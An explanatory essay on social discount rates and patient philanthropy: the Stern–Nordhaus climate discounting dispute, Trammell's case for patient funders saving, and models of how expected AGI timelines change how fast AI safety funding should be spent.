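# Patient philanthropy, social discount rates and when to spend money on AI safety

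## The Stern–Nordhaus dispute over discounting the future

Patient philanthropy is the practice of investing charitable money now to give away a larger sum later. A foundation that invests $1 million instead of spending it this year may have several times as much to give in thirty years, but by then the need may have changed or the chance to help may have gone. The choice is more pressing for funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because that technology may arrive within years.

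A funder who cares about future people as much as present ones still has to work out what a later benefit is worth compared with the same benefit today. Economists' standard method for this is discounting, and their best-known argument about it was over climate change. From 2006 onwards, the British economist Nicholas Stern and the American economist William Nordhaus used much the same method but gave governments very different advice.

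### How discounting works

Discounting a future benefit means reducing its value by some percentage for each year of waiting. At 5% a year, $105 next year is worth $100 now. In *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks how much consumption society should be willing to give up today to gain one unit at a later date. The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker discounts future consumption. If society should be willing to give up half a unit today to gain one unit in fifty years, that rate is about 1.4%.

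One reason to discount the future is impatience. Pure time preference, which economists often write as δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. With δ at 1.5%, the well-being of a person fifty years from now counts for a little less than half as much as ours.

Growth is a separate reason to discount the future, and even a perfectly patient person can accept it. If people a century from now are richer than we are, an extra dollar will do less for them than for us. How much less depends on the elasticity, η (eta), which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. In *Discounting climate change* (2008), the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta compares a person who consumes $360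 a year with one who consumes $36,000. At η = 1, losing 1% of consumption is equally bad for both, but at η = 2, the poor person's loss of $3.60 is as bad as the rich person losing half their consumption.

Humanity may also go extinct before the benefits arrive. Dasgupta cites a 1965 result by Menahem Yaari that a planner who faces a constant yearly risk of human extinction can plan as though the risk did not exist, provided they discount future well-being at a rate equal to the risk. Extinction risk therefore raises the discount rate in the same way as impatience, although a planner may accept one reason for discounting and reject the other.

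The Ramsey formula puts these parts together:

social discount rate = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. A unit of consumption that arrives a year late goes to people who consume 1 + g times as much, which divides its value by (1 + g) to the power η. Pure time preference divides it again by 1 + δ. When the numbers are small, the two percentage discounts add, which gives the sum in the formula. Economists named the formula after Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save, though they derived it from his model only later. The rate can be negative. Dasgupta notes that with δ at zero, η at 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, it comes to −2%, so a dollar for our poorer descendants would count for more than a dollar for us.

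### Two sets of numbers

Stern led a review of the economics of climate change for the UK government, published in October 2006. He set δ at 0.1% and η at 1 and assumed growth of about 1.3% a year, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus, who had built DICE, one of the first computer models to combine the climate and the economy, replied in 2007. In his baseline, he set δ at 1.5% and η at 2 and assumed growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%.

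Nordhaus's rate in the 2007 dispute was 5.5%, but some papers put it at about 4.3%. That figure comes from Dasgupta, who took δ = 3% and η = 1 from a 1994 book by Nordhaus and combined them with Stern's growth forecast of 1.3%. Goulder and Williams (2012), in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation*, then reprinted Dasgupta's numbers under the label "Nordhaus (2007)".

| Calibration | δ | η | g | Rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
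|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2006) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $249,000 |
| Nordhaus (1994), with Stern's growth rate | 3% | 1 | 1.3% | 4.3% | about $14,800 |
| Nordhaus (2007) | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about $4,700 |

At Stern's rate, it is worth paying up to $249,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage a century from now, compared with only $4,700 at Nordhaus's rate. This 53-fold gap comes entirely from compounding a difference of about four percentage points.

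Stern called for strong action at once, which Dasgupta says would cost rich countries about 2% of their output each year. Nordhaus favoured a "climate policy ramp" that starts gently and tightens. Goulder and Williams compare the results of running Nordhaus's model with each man's discounting parameters. With Nordhaus's, the best policy cut emissions by 14% in 2015, 25% in 2050 and 43% in 2100, and the carbon price in 2015 was $35 a ton. With Stern's, the best policy cut emissions by 53% in 2015, and the price was $360. The climate science and the rest of the model were the same in both runs, so Nordhaus could attribute the whole disagreement to discounting.

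### Ethics or market returns

Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person's date of birth is no reason to give their well-being less weight. He set δ above zero only to allow for the risk of extinction, which at 0.1% a year compounds to nearly 10% over a century. In a postscript to the review, he imagined a grandparent telling a grandchild that the child's consumption deserves less than half the weight of the grandparent's own, simply because it comes fifty years later. Ramsey had already called such discounting "ethically indefensible". The Australian economist John Quiggin (2006) defends Stern in *Stern and the critics on discounting* with an example adapted from Brad DeLong. If δ is 2%, someone born in 1960 counts for twice as much as someone born in 1995, who counts for twice as much as someone born in 2030.

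Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn challenged the analogy with a family in 2007. They pointed out that parents care more for their own children than for strangers, and that few people think this is wrong. On their view, a society may likewise care somewhat less about its more distant descendants. An overview from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes both this objection and a mathematical one. In models with an endless future and productive investment, a δ of zero can require every generation to put off consuming for the sake of the next. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued for a positive δ on this basis.

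Nordhaus objected to the whole procedure. He argued that δ and η have to fit the returns investors earn and the amounts people save, because those reveal how a society trades the present against the future. He said an economist who substituted his own ethics was practising "Government House utilitarianism", the outlook of a colonial governor. His own parameters show that what mattered to him was matching the overall rate to the market. Between 1994 and 2007 he halved δ and doubled η, yet the overall rate stayed within the range of market returns on capital. Quiggin wrote in 2006 that Nordhaus seemed to have fixed η and the total first, then calculated δ as the residual.

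The argument from opportunity cost also applies directly to philanthropists. Suppose that climate change will do $100 trillion of damage in 100 years and that spending $10 trillion now would prevent it. A Cato Institute paper calculates that $10 trillion invested at 3% would grow to more than $190 trillion, more than enough to compensate the victims. At 2% it would grow to only about $70 trillion, so prevention would be the better choice. The argument requires an asset that can preserve wealth safely for a century and someone who will hand over the money at the end. The paper expresses doubt that either exists. A foundation with its own endowment is better placed than a government to hand over the money, at least for a few decades.

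Nordhaus's appeal to the market also leaves open which return to use. Quiggin reports that US government bonds have historically paid about 1% a year after inflation, and shares about 7%. Standard theory, with plausible attitudes to risk, predicts a gap of no more than half a percentage point, and economists have not agreed on why the actual gap is so large. Nordhaus matched his rate to the return on risky capital. Starting instead from a return of 1% to 2% on safe bonds, with growth at about the same rate, gives δ = 0 and η = 1, almost exactly Stern's position. Dasgupta adds that private returns mislead when investments do damage that their owners do not pay for. A power plant, for example, can make a profit for its owner while causing a net loss to the world.

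Goulder and Williams argue that much of the dispute arises because people use "discount rate" for two different rates. One converts future consumption into the amount of present consumption that would add equally to social welfare, and its value depends on ethics. The other is the return on capital, the rate at which a society can turn present consumption into future consumption. The two need not be equal. This distinction seems right, and it matters more for a philanthropist than for a climate negotiator, since someone with money to invest needs to know both rates.

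### Dasgupta's objection about saving

Dasgupta agreed with Stern that δ should be close to zero but thought his η was too low. He tested it in a deliberately simple model economy where all output comes from accumulated wealth, the return on investment is a constant r, and there is no outside technical progress. Under the best plan, consumption grows at (r − δ)/η a year, which is 3.9% with r at 4% and Stern's values. Wealth must grow at the same rate, and since a year's output is 4% of wealth, people would have to save 97.5% of their income. Dasgupta called this absurd because the generations who benefit would be vastly richer than the one making the sacrifice. The required saving rate falls to about 49% at η = 2 and about 32% at η = 3. He recommended an η of 2 to 3, perhaps higher.

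Stern replied that the model was very artificial. Dasgupta agreed, but asked how else anyone could see the effect of an ethical parameter, which is hard to isolate in the big climate models. Quiggin objected more specifically that most growth in real economies comes from technical progress, which makes later generations richer without any sacrifice by earlier ones, so the best rate of saving is far lower than in the model. He also denied that society has an unlimited supply of riskless projects paying 4%, since safe bonds would then pay 4% too.

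That answer depends mostly on technical progress. A lower return alone hardly changes the result, since Dasgupta's formula still gives a saving rate of 93% with r at 1.5%. His figure of 97.5% therefore doesn't predict how much an actual country would have to save under Stern's values, but his doubt about η still stands. A higher η also raises the social discount rate, which is 4% with η at 3, δ at 0.1% and growth at 1.3%, so a person can hold that all generations count equally and still end up closer to Nordhaus's rate than to Stern's.

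### What economists and governments use

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommendation for a long-run, risk-free social discount rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Most did not use the simple Ramsey formula to arrive at their rates. The median is much closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's 5.5%, though the comparison slightly favors Stern because Nordhaus's rate includes a risk premium.

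In 2023 the Biden administration adopted the same figure, a uniform 2%, for judging regulations, replacing rates of 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption. President Trump brought the old pair back in early 2025, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by the budget director, Russell Vought (2025), also restored the 1992 guidance on analysing federal programs. When the Cato Institute reran the climate model behind the Biden administration's estimates, raising the near-term rate from 2% to 3% cut the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide from $183 to $78.

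The UK Treasury long used a discount rate of 3.5% for public projects. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, who co-wrote the 2018 survey, reviewed that rate at the Treasury's request. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) breaks it down into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with η at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk, which is ten times Stern's allowance for extinction. They recommended 3%, made up of a risk-free rate of 2% plus 1% because most projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well. For projects that pay off most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation, they proposed only 1.5%. The government has since lowered its headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026).

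Freeman and Groom would also lower the rate for more distant benefits, to 2.5% after thirty years and 2.25% after seventy-five. The economist Martin Weitzman gave one argument for such a schedule. Suppose that the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar in 100 years is then worth either 37 cents or less than one cent today. The average is about 19 cents, which is what a constant rate of 1.7% would give. For benefits further in the future, the 1% case makes up more of the average, so the equivalent constant rate falls closer to 1%.

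### From governments to a funder

Governments mostly want a single discount rate, but a philanthropist can combine Stern's ethical parameters with Nordhaus's rate of return. Suppose a foundation does this, earning 5.5% a year after inflation. In fifty years, $1 million becomes about $14.5 million. Each of those dollars does about half as much good as a dollar today, because the people it helps will be richer and there is some chance that nobody will be alive to help. The foundation still does about seven times as much good as it would by spending at once. With Dasgupta's preferred η of 3, waiting does only twice as much good. With Nordhaus's own parameters, waiting has no advantage, because his discount rate equals the return.

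This example uses a return for risky capital. On safe bonds at 1.5%, the same foundation would gain only about 5% over the fifty years. But a funder with a low δ and a high return has a reason to invest first and give later, and the economist Philip Trammell bases a general case for patient saving on the gap between the two.

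## Trammell's argument that patient funders should save

A patient funder can gain by waiting because most investors are impatient. Trammell, then at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, gave an example in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...*, an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020). An investment pays 6% a year, and economic growth makes it 4% more expensive each year to raise someone's well-being by a given amount. If people are content with 6%, they must value their own well-being 2% less for each year it is delayed. A funder who values well-being equally whenever it occurs can do about 2% more good for each year of waiting.

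Trammell finds the same impatience in land prices. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so a buyer who can wait a century gets the land from then on for the other 10%. Trammell (2020) concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, on standard assumptions, patient funders should usually invest most of their money.

### One funder

In the simplest model, one cause has a single funder. The fund earns a return r, and η now applies to spending on the cause instead of a person's consumption. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* explains that this is Ramsey's savings model with a philanthropist in place of a nation.

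A dollar saved for a year becomes 1 + r dollars, but the good it does counts for δ less. If spending were the same in both years, moving a dollar from this year to next would gain r − δ. The funder should therefore keep moving money later until diminishing returns cancel the gain. If next year's spending is higher by a proportion g, an extra dollar does about ηg less good then, so the gain is cancelled when ηg = r − δ. Under the best plan, spending grows at (r − δ)/η a year, as consumption did in Dasgupta's model economy.

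The spending rate follows from this. A fund that gives away a share s of its capital each year grows at r − s. For spending to remain the same share of the fund, the fund must grow as fast as the spending does, which gives

spending rate = r − (r − δ)/η

With η at 1, the spending rate equals δ, whatever the return. A $100 million fund gives away $2 million in its first year if δ is 2%, and $200,000 if δ is 0.2%. The more patient fund grows faster, and its yearly giving overtakes the other's after about 128 years. A higher η narrows the gap in first-year giving. With η at 2 and a 5% return, the two funds would give $3.5 million and $2.6 million.

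Even a perfectly patient funder has to allow for the hazard rate, the yearly chance that saved money becomes unusable for its purpose, for example because thieves or governments take it. In this model the hazard rate adds to δ, just as extinction risk does in Stern's calculation.

Trammell used the η = 1 rule to judge donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He roughly estimated in the interview that they were spending about 5% of their resources a year. That would be right if their δ, including hazards, were also 5%, which he thought somewhat high.

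### Two funders of the same cause

Most causes have several funders, and Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, shows that differences in their patience greatly affect when each should spend. Suppose an impatient funder with $90 million and a patient one with $10 million support the same cause, and both care about total spending, whoever pays. The patient funder thinks the cause gets too much money early on and too little later. It can't stop its partner from spending, but it can save its own money for later. The impatient funder then has no reason to save, because it expects the patient one to cover the later years. As a result, the impatient funder pays for everything until some date, when the patient funder takes over.

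When both commit to their schedules at the outset and η is 1, the length of the wait, T, follows from two conditions. Total spending cannot jump at the changeover, because one of the funders would then gain by moving a dollar across it. The impatient budget must also run out at exactly that moment. Together these give

T = ln(1 + (δi/δp)(Bi/Bp))/δi

where B is a funder's budget and i and p mark the impatient and the patient funder. With δi at 2%, δp at 0.2% and the budgets above, T is about 225 years. This is an illustration derived from the model's assumptions, and it is sensitive to them. For other values of η, the same reasoning holds with each δ replaced by the spending rate that funder would choose alone. The table gives the wait for both values of η, with a 5% return in the second case.

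| Impatient budget ÷ patient budget | Wait if η = 1 | Wait if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 37 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 120 years | 24 years |
| 9 | 225 years | 74 years |
| 99 | 345 years | 140 years |

The case for waiting centuries therefore depends on returns diminishing fairly slowly as spending on the cause rises. If they diminish faster, the patient funder should still wait, but in most of these cases for decades.

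The impatient funder does better still if it can commit first. It can spend faster than it otherwise would and leave the cause short of money sooner, knowing that the patient funder will step in. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. If neither can commit and each responds to the other as time passes, his model has many possible outcomes, some better for both funders than others. A patient funder can reach a better outcome by paying its partner to slow down, for instance by promising to match whatever the partner spends on the cause in twenty years' time.

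Trammell shows that the gain from acting patiently grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the money shrinks. Suppose that in the η = 1 example, the $10 million fund copied its partner and gave away 2% a year. The cause would get about 10% more each year than under the patient plan for the first 225 years, but only about a twentieth as much by year 400. This is because a small funder adds little to what others already give, so it makes much more difference by saving its money for years when it is the only funder left.

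The result depends on no new donors appearing in the meantime, which is hard to believe over centuries. Trammell replied in the interview that even a two-thirds chance of enough new money to make the fund worthless would only cut its expected value to a third, and that the gains at stake are many times larger than this loss.

In the comments on *Phil Trammell*, a forum post by Pablo (2020), Trammell wrote that a perfectly patient funder who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich, ordinarily impatient funder should start spending after about fifty years. A funder who wants to raise human consumption in general might have to wait a thousand years, until the fund is a large fraction of world wealth. He thought such a fund would probably never get there, but that waiting would still do the most good on average. The interview includes a case deliberately unfavourable to waiting, in which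 the money can only be given to ordinary investors in rich countries. With growth of 2% and returns of 4.4%, the investors would be about 250 times richer after 279 years, but the fund would be 165,000 times larger. By Trammell's calculation, giving it to them would then do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today.

### Compulsory payouts

US foundations must give away at least 5% of their assets each year, so a fund with a 5% return cannot grow. After 225 years, the $10 million fund in the example would still hold $10 million, instead of more than $500 billion. In a 2021 paper, Trammell finds that payout rules can greatly reduce the good a patient funder does, by that funder's own values. In the extreme case of a tiny share, the funder would give up nearly its whole budget to be free to set its own schedule.

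Trammell wrote while the US Congress was considering a bill to require payouts from donor-advised funds, which hold and invest money that donors must eventually give to charity. Critics saw the nearly $150 billion in these funds as money withheld from charities. Trammell replied that saving is a rational response when others spend too fast. Pressure to give sooner has continued, and Bridgespan (2026) reviews efforts to speed up giving by major American donors.

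The model leaves out the main public reason for such rules, which is to stop private foundations from accumulating unlimited wealth and power. A funder can accept that reason and still save where the law allows. One forum commenter argued that someone may favour tighter rules for everyone without wanting to put their own causes at a disadvantage in the meantime.

### Confiscation and changing values

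A fund that waits two centuries has to survive that long, and its trustees have to keep the founder's values. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he had looked briefly at institutions with clear values that were meant to last. They kept those values for roughly 200 years, which suggested a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year. Adding that rate to the patient funder's δ in the nine-to-one example (with η = 1) shortens the wait from 225 years to about 164, and the fund has a 44% chance of lasting that long. The basic argument for saving fails if the hazard rate exceeds the impatience built into market returns, as Trammell said.

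The history of long-term funds is discouraging. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for generations, but as Trammell recalls it, Philadelphia spent its share after about a century and Boston kept its share in low-yielding bonds. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, adds that the American estate of Wellington Burt shrank from about $400 million to $100 million in real terms over almost a century of exceptional economic growth, even though none of it was confiscated. Gwern also points to the temples, monasteries and Islamic charitable trusts, or waqfs, whose founders meant them to last forever.

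Trammell replied that these failures were not independent. One conquest can wipe out every waqf in a region, so a long list of closures is compatible with a low yearly risk. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, a trust has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. He is right about the statistics, but they only show that the risk could be low and give no reason to think it is.

His better argument is that uncertainty about the hazard rate favours saving, for the reason Weitzman gave about discount rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year, a fund has about a 40% chance of lasting 225 years. If the rate were known to be 1.05%, the average of the two, the chance would be about 9%.

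The risk may also grow with the fund, which is a harder problem. Waqfs came to own, as Trammell recalls, between a tenth and a third of some Middle Eastern economies before governments took much of their property. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, estimates a chance of about 100% that governments would outlaw patient foundations that grew as large as the arithmetic implies. Trammell suggests spreading the money across many separate donors and trusts. That might help with thieves and ambitious trustees, but voters who object to the total could still tax it. His estimate of 0.5% comes mostly from institutions that never grew very large, so it probably understates the risk to a fund that keeps saving for as long as his model recommends.

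A fund may also stick to its original purpose for too long. ScotsCare, a charity founded about four centuries ago for poor Scots in London, may now have more money than its beneficiaries need. Trammell accepts that founders have to choose between trustees who might drift from the mission and a charter that might bind trustees to a mistake.

### Learning while waiting

Waiting also gives a funder time to learn what works. A donor 200 years ago could not have known to buy malaria nets, because nobody yet understood germs. Lempel replied in the interview that a thoughtful donor in the 1950s or 1960s might well have funded work to prevent nuclear war or eradicate smallpox, and Trammell agreed that the historical evidence is ambiguous.

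Some of this knowledge also costs money. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed the debate over timing, separates learning that happens anyway from learning that a funder causes by paying for research or trying things out. Only the first kind is a reason to wait. Trammell argues that funders should pay for research early only if it improves later giving by more than the interest the money would have earned, which is the same test he applies to any other spending. If a fund needs an answer in a hundred years and the research takes twenty, it can start in year eighty with far more money. Research into when to spend is an exception, because it may show that the fund should spend now.

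### Letting the poor invest for themselves

Bouchard's first argument is that a foundation should not invest on behalf of people who could invest the money themselves. If $10 billion earns 7% a year, it becomes $8.68 trillion in a century, whether a foundation holds the shares or poor families do. The families would surely rather have the money now. If they spent it on food or a roof, that would show they had better uses for it than shares.

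Trammell replied that people are impatient and care less about their descendants than an impartial funder would. He would do what is best for the recipients and their descendants together, which means being more patient than the recipients want. Another commenter pointed out that most of the poor people of 2126 don't exist yet, and that little of the money given to their great-grandparents will reach them. Bouchard calls this attitude paternalistic. It is somewhat paternalistic, but so is any gift that isn't cash. A stronger argument on Bouchard's side is that poor families can sometimes earn higher returns than the stock market. A commenter cited trials of cash transfers in which a durable tin roof returned at least 19% a year, because its owner no longer had to replace a thatched one every two years. Trammell doubts that such returns can compound for long, because families consume most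 of the extra income.

Bouchard also compares lives saved. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion spent now through charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends would save about 1.8 million people. In a century, if today's poorest countries are as rich as the United States is now, a life might cost $7.5 million to save, and $8.68 trillion would save fewer than 1.2 million. With an assumed return of 7.5%, waiting would save slightly more lives than spending now, but with 5.2%, the average real return on world shares over the past 125 years, it would save only about 212,000.

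Trammell replies that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better than today, until patient funders control a large share of the money for the cause. It doesn't require a wait of a hundred years. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* makes a similar but more modest case for saving. Incomes at the top of the world's poorest tenth have grown by 2.62% a year over 35 years, so if η is 1, a fund earning 5.2% can do about 2.6% more good for each year it waits. But GiveWell sometimes uses an η of 1.59, which cuts the gain to about 1%, so a 1% yearly risk of losing the money would cancel it. The case for saving looks weak on these numbers for a funder who wants to help the global poor.

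### Whether the present is unusually influential

Saving also makes little sense if money can do far more good now than it ever will again. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live at "the hinge of history", because the next few centuries may decide whether humanity survives. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that humanity could last for a million more centuries, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if ours were the most influential. People also tend to overrate the importance of events they can see. Critics, including the philosopher Toby Ord, answered that early centuries deserve more weight because they shape all the later ones. Wiblin guessed that there was about a 10% chance that this century offers an especially good opportunity.

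Trammell thinks much of this debate doesn't address the question a funder faces. If the next 400 years were all equally important, a funder should still invest, since there would be far more to spend in year 350. Spending now makes sense only if this year or decade stands out. The present need only be the most important time in the next ten centuries or so, he says, rather than the most important ever, because a fund may not survive for long.

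A high risk of extinction doesn't necessarily favor spending now. If everyone knew that the risk was 1% a year, investors would demand a return about one percentage point higher, which would roughly compensate a funder for waiting. This reasoning fails if investors overlook the danger, and Trammell notes that interest rates barely moved during the Cuban missile crisis. The reasoning also fails if money spent now could lower the risk permanently, because the benefit would then recur every year.

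By this standard, even a severe crisis may be the wrong time to spend. Trammell thought that patient funders should hold back during the COVID-19 pandemic, since most of the harm would fall within a few years and governments were willing to pay. Discussing the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which he helped to develop, he said that a patient fund does the most good when need rises sharply or other funding falls (quoted in Inside Philanthropy, 2021).

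### When Trammell thinks the case fails

Trammell considers the argument's claim about human psychology its weakest point. Some economists think that people who seem impatient are responding to the uncertainty of future rewards. If these economists are right, market returns contain no reward for patience. Most economists disagree, and Trammell sides with them. He also accepts that patient philanthropy would be a mistake if it turned out to be ethically right to favour the present.

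In 2020 Trammell estimated a chance of about one in three that within five years he would come to favour less saving. He added that a funder can always spend saved money later but can't take back what it has spent, although a missed chance to prevent a catastrophe is just as irreversible.

Trammell's most specific exception was AI. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if a technology that transforms society is likely within about ten years, funders have an important but brief opportunity and should spend a lot now. AI could cause a catastrophe, or it could make everyone so rich that later philanthropy had little left to do. If transformative AI is further off, he thought the answer was unclear, because AI might also raise investment returns and help institutions keep to their founders' aims for much longer.

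## How the prospect of AGI changes the timing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Its arrival may be a deadline for a fund that pays for AI safety, because work on making AGI safe has to happen beforehand. Any money still invested by then may be too late to help.

### Adding a deadline to the formula

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, or roughly an even chance within seven years, and that money saved for AI safety is worthless afterwards. The 10% is then a hazard rate and adds to δ. For a single funder with η at 1, the spending rate equals δ, so a funder whose δ was 0.2% before adding the hazard rate should give away 10.2% a year.

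In the example with an impatient funder who has $90 million and a patient one who has $10 million, the patient funder's best plan was to wait 225 years. With ten points added to each δ, the wait becomes

T = ln(1 + (0.12/0.102) × 9)/0.12 ≈ 20 years

The chance that AGI arrives before then is about 87%, so the patient funder will probably never spend its money. Without AGI, the impatient funder's δ is 2%, ten times the patient funder's 0.2%. The prospect of AGI raises these rates to 12% and 10.2%. Both funders are then impatient, so the patient one gains little by acting differently from the other.

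If there is an even chance that money will be as useful after AGI as before, AGI adds only five percentage points to δ, and the single funder gives away 5.2% a year. The formula assumes that the chance of AGI is the same every year and that spending does good at once. Neither assumption is likely to be true of AI safety, so several researchers have built models specifically for it.

### Models of spending on AI safety

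Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can buy research on making AGI safe or influence over the people who will build it, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine preparedness, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

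where S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and l sets how steeply the chance rises. This makes an S-shaped curve, on which early work achieves little, later work achieves a lot, and the last improvements again add little. The best schedule maximises the chance of success averaged over all the dates when AGI might arrive, with a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes.

Cook guessed the inputs and wrote that he had spent as little as five minutes on some of them. He assumed that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. He also assumed that influence has a half-life of about three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The table shows the best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, with ranges where Cook and Corlouer report more than one figure.

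| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders of AI safety were then spending an estimated 3% a year at most. The best schedule beat spending a constant 4% a year by 39% in the medium case with AGI expected in 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with AGI expected in 2050. Difficulty has opposite effects at different dates because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, the fund starts on the flat part of the curve and does better to grow before spending, but if AGI is close, it has no time to grow.

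The model can also include a late warning, after which the funder knows that AGI is coming and can spend some of its remaining money. The results in the table don't include this warning. A warning that let the funder spend 10% of its money in the last six months improved the result by 36%. It also raised the best rate of early spending, even though a late opportunity might seem like a reason to save. One likely reason is that Cook assumed last-minute money achieves more when a funder already has research and influence to build on.

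Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for a schedule that did well across the whole range. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, and this version included late spending, but its results are probably a better guide than the 35% figure, which requires confidence in one set of guesses. Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was that it couldn't properly include safety research funded by others.

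Michael Dickens's earlier model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gave much lower spending rates. In this model, a funder chooses a budget once a decade, and humanity survives if total research reaches some unknown threshold before AGI arrives. With a median AGI date around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3% a year. Even with a median only ten years away, it was 5% for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that.

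Most of the gap between the models comes from how they value money left over after AGI. Cook and Corlouer's model gives it no value. In Dickens's model, the funder can spend it on other good things if humanity survives, and the benefit rises with the logarithm of the amount left, so the funder always has a reason to keep some back. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money was worthless, and the best plan was to spend far more each decade, or in some conditions the whole budget at once. The models also differ on what money buys. Cook and Corlouer's funder has to buy influence before it gets more expensive, while Dickens's can turn any sum into research instantly.

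In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) takes a simpler approach to deciding how fast to give away his own donor-advised fund. He now assumes that money will be useless after the singularity, his term for AI's transformation of the world. If he knew the date, he would give an equal amount each year until then. Since he doesn't, he divides the money among the possible dates in proportion to their probability. If five and ten years were equally likely, he would spread half the money over five years and half over ten. He would therefore give 15% of the original sum each year for the first five years and 5% each year for the next five.

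Under Dickens's rule, a philanthropist whose median estimate for the singularity is seven years away would spend about 20% of starting wealth in the first year and less each year after. This is about twice the 10.2% from the formula, though a 10% hazard rate also has a median of about seven years. The rate is higher because his rule sets aside a separate budget for each possible date, and the budgets for early dates must be spent quickly. He recommends recalculating every year, since each year without a singularity makes later dates more likely. The model leaves out investment returns, which one commenter thought a serious omission because some funds that bet on AI had earned 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that he expects about 5% after inflation and that shares that have done very well for several years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

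### How AI timelines have changed

AI timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, usually with a probability for each date. Cook and Corlouer's inputs describe the world in October 2022, when the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. They gave AI safety a starting budget of $4 billion, growing at first by 20% a year. They based this budget on fortunes totaling about $32 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

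Forecast dates have since moved much closer. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even the one who expected this soonest had given only even odds of it happening before 2029. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

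Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their simpler extrapolations put the first milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress over 18 months had been faster than nearly all forecasters, including himself, had expected.

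If saved money becomes useless once AI beats top experts, these odds imply that a single funder with η = 1 should give away roughly 30% to 60% of its capital within a year. None of the cases in Cook and Corlouer's table has a deadline this close.

A funder doesn't need exact timelines, however. In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. Changing one's credence in the 2027 forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference to the result, but larger changes mattered more. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date and then switched to the earlier one gained up to 40% by changing its schedule, while a funder who switched the other way gained about 20%.

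A likely date for AGI may still be a poor one to plan for if money can achieve little by then. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, uses "leverage" to mean how much good an effort would do if AGI came at a given time. For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill estimate how good that future would be if AI fully automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. They rate 2035 highest, since AGI in 2027 would bring more danger of a few people seizing power, and by 2045 authoritarian governments might have more control.

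They estimate that work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% or 54% more than work aimed at 2035 to do the same good. They think researchers and policy experts who can start at once may manage this. Money is harder to use quickly, because a few years is too short to train people and build organisations that can absorb tens of billions of dollars. They therefore advise funders to aim closer to 2035.

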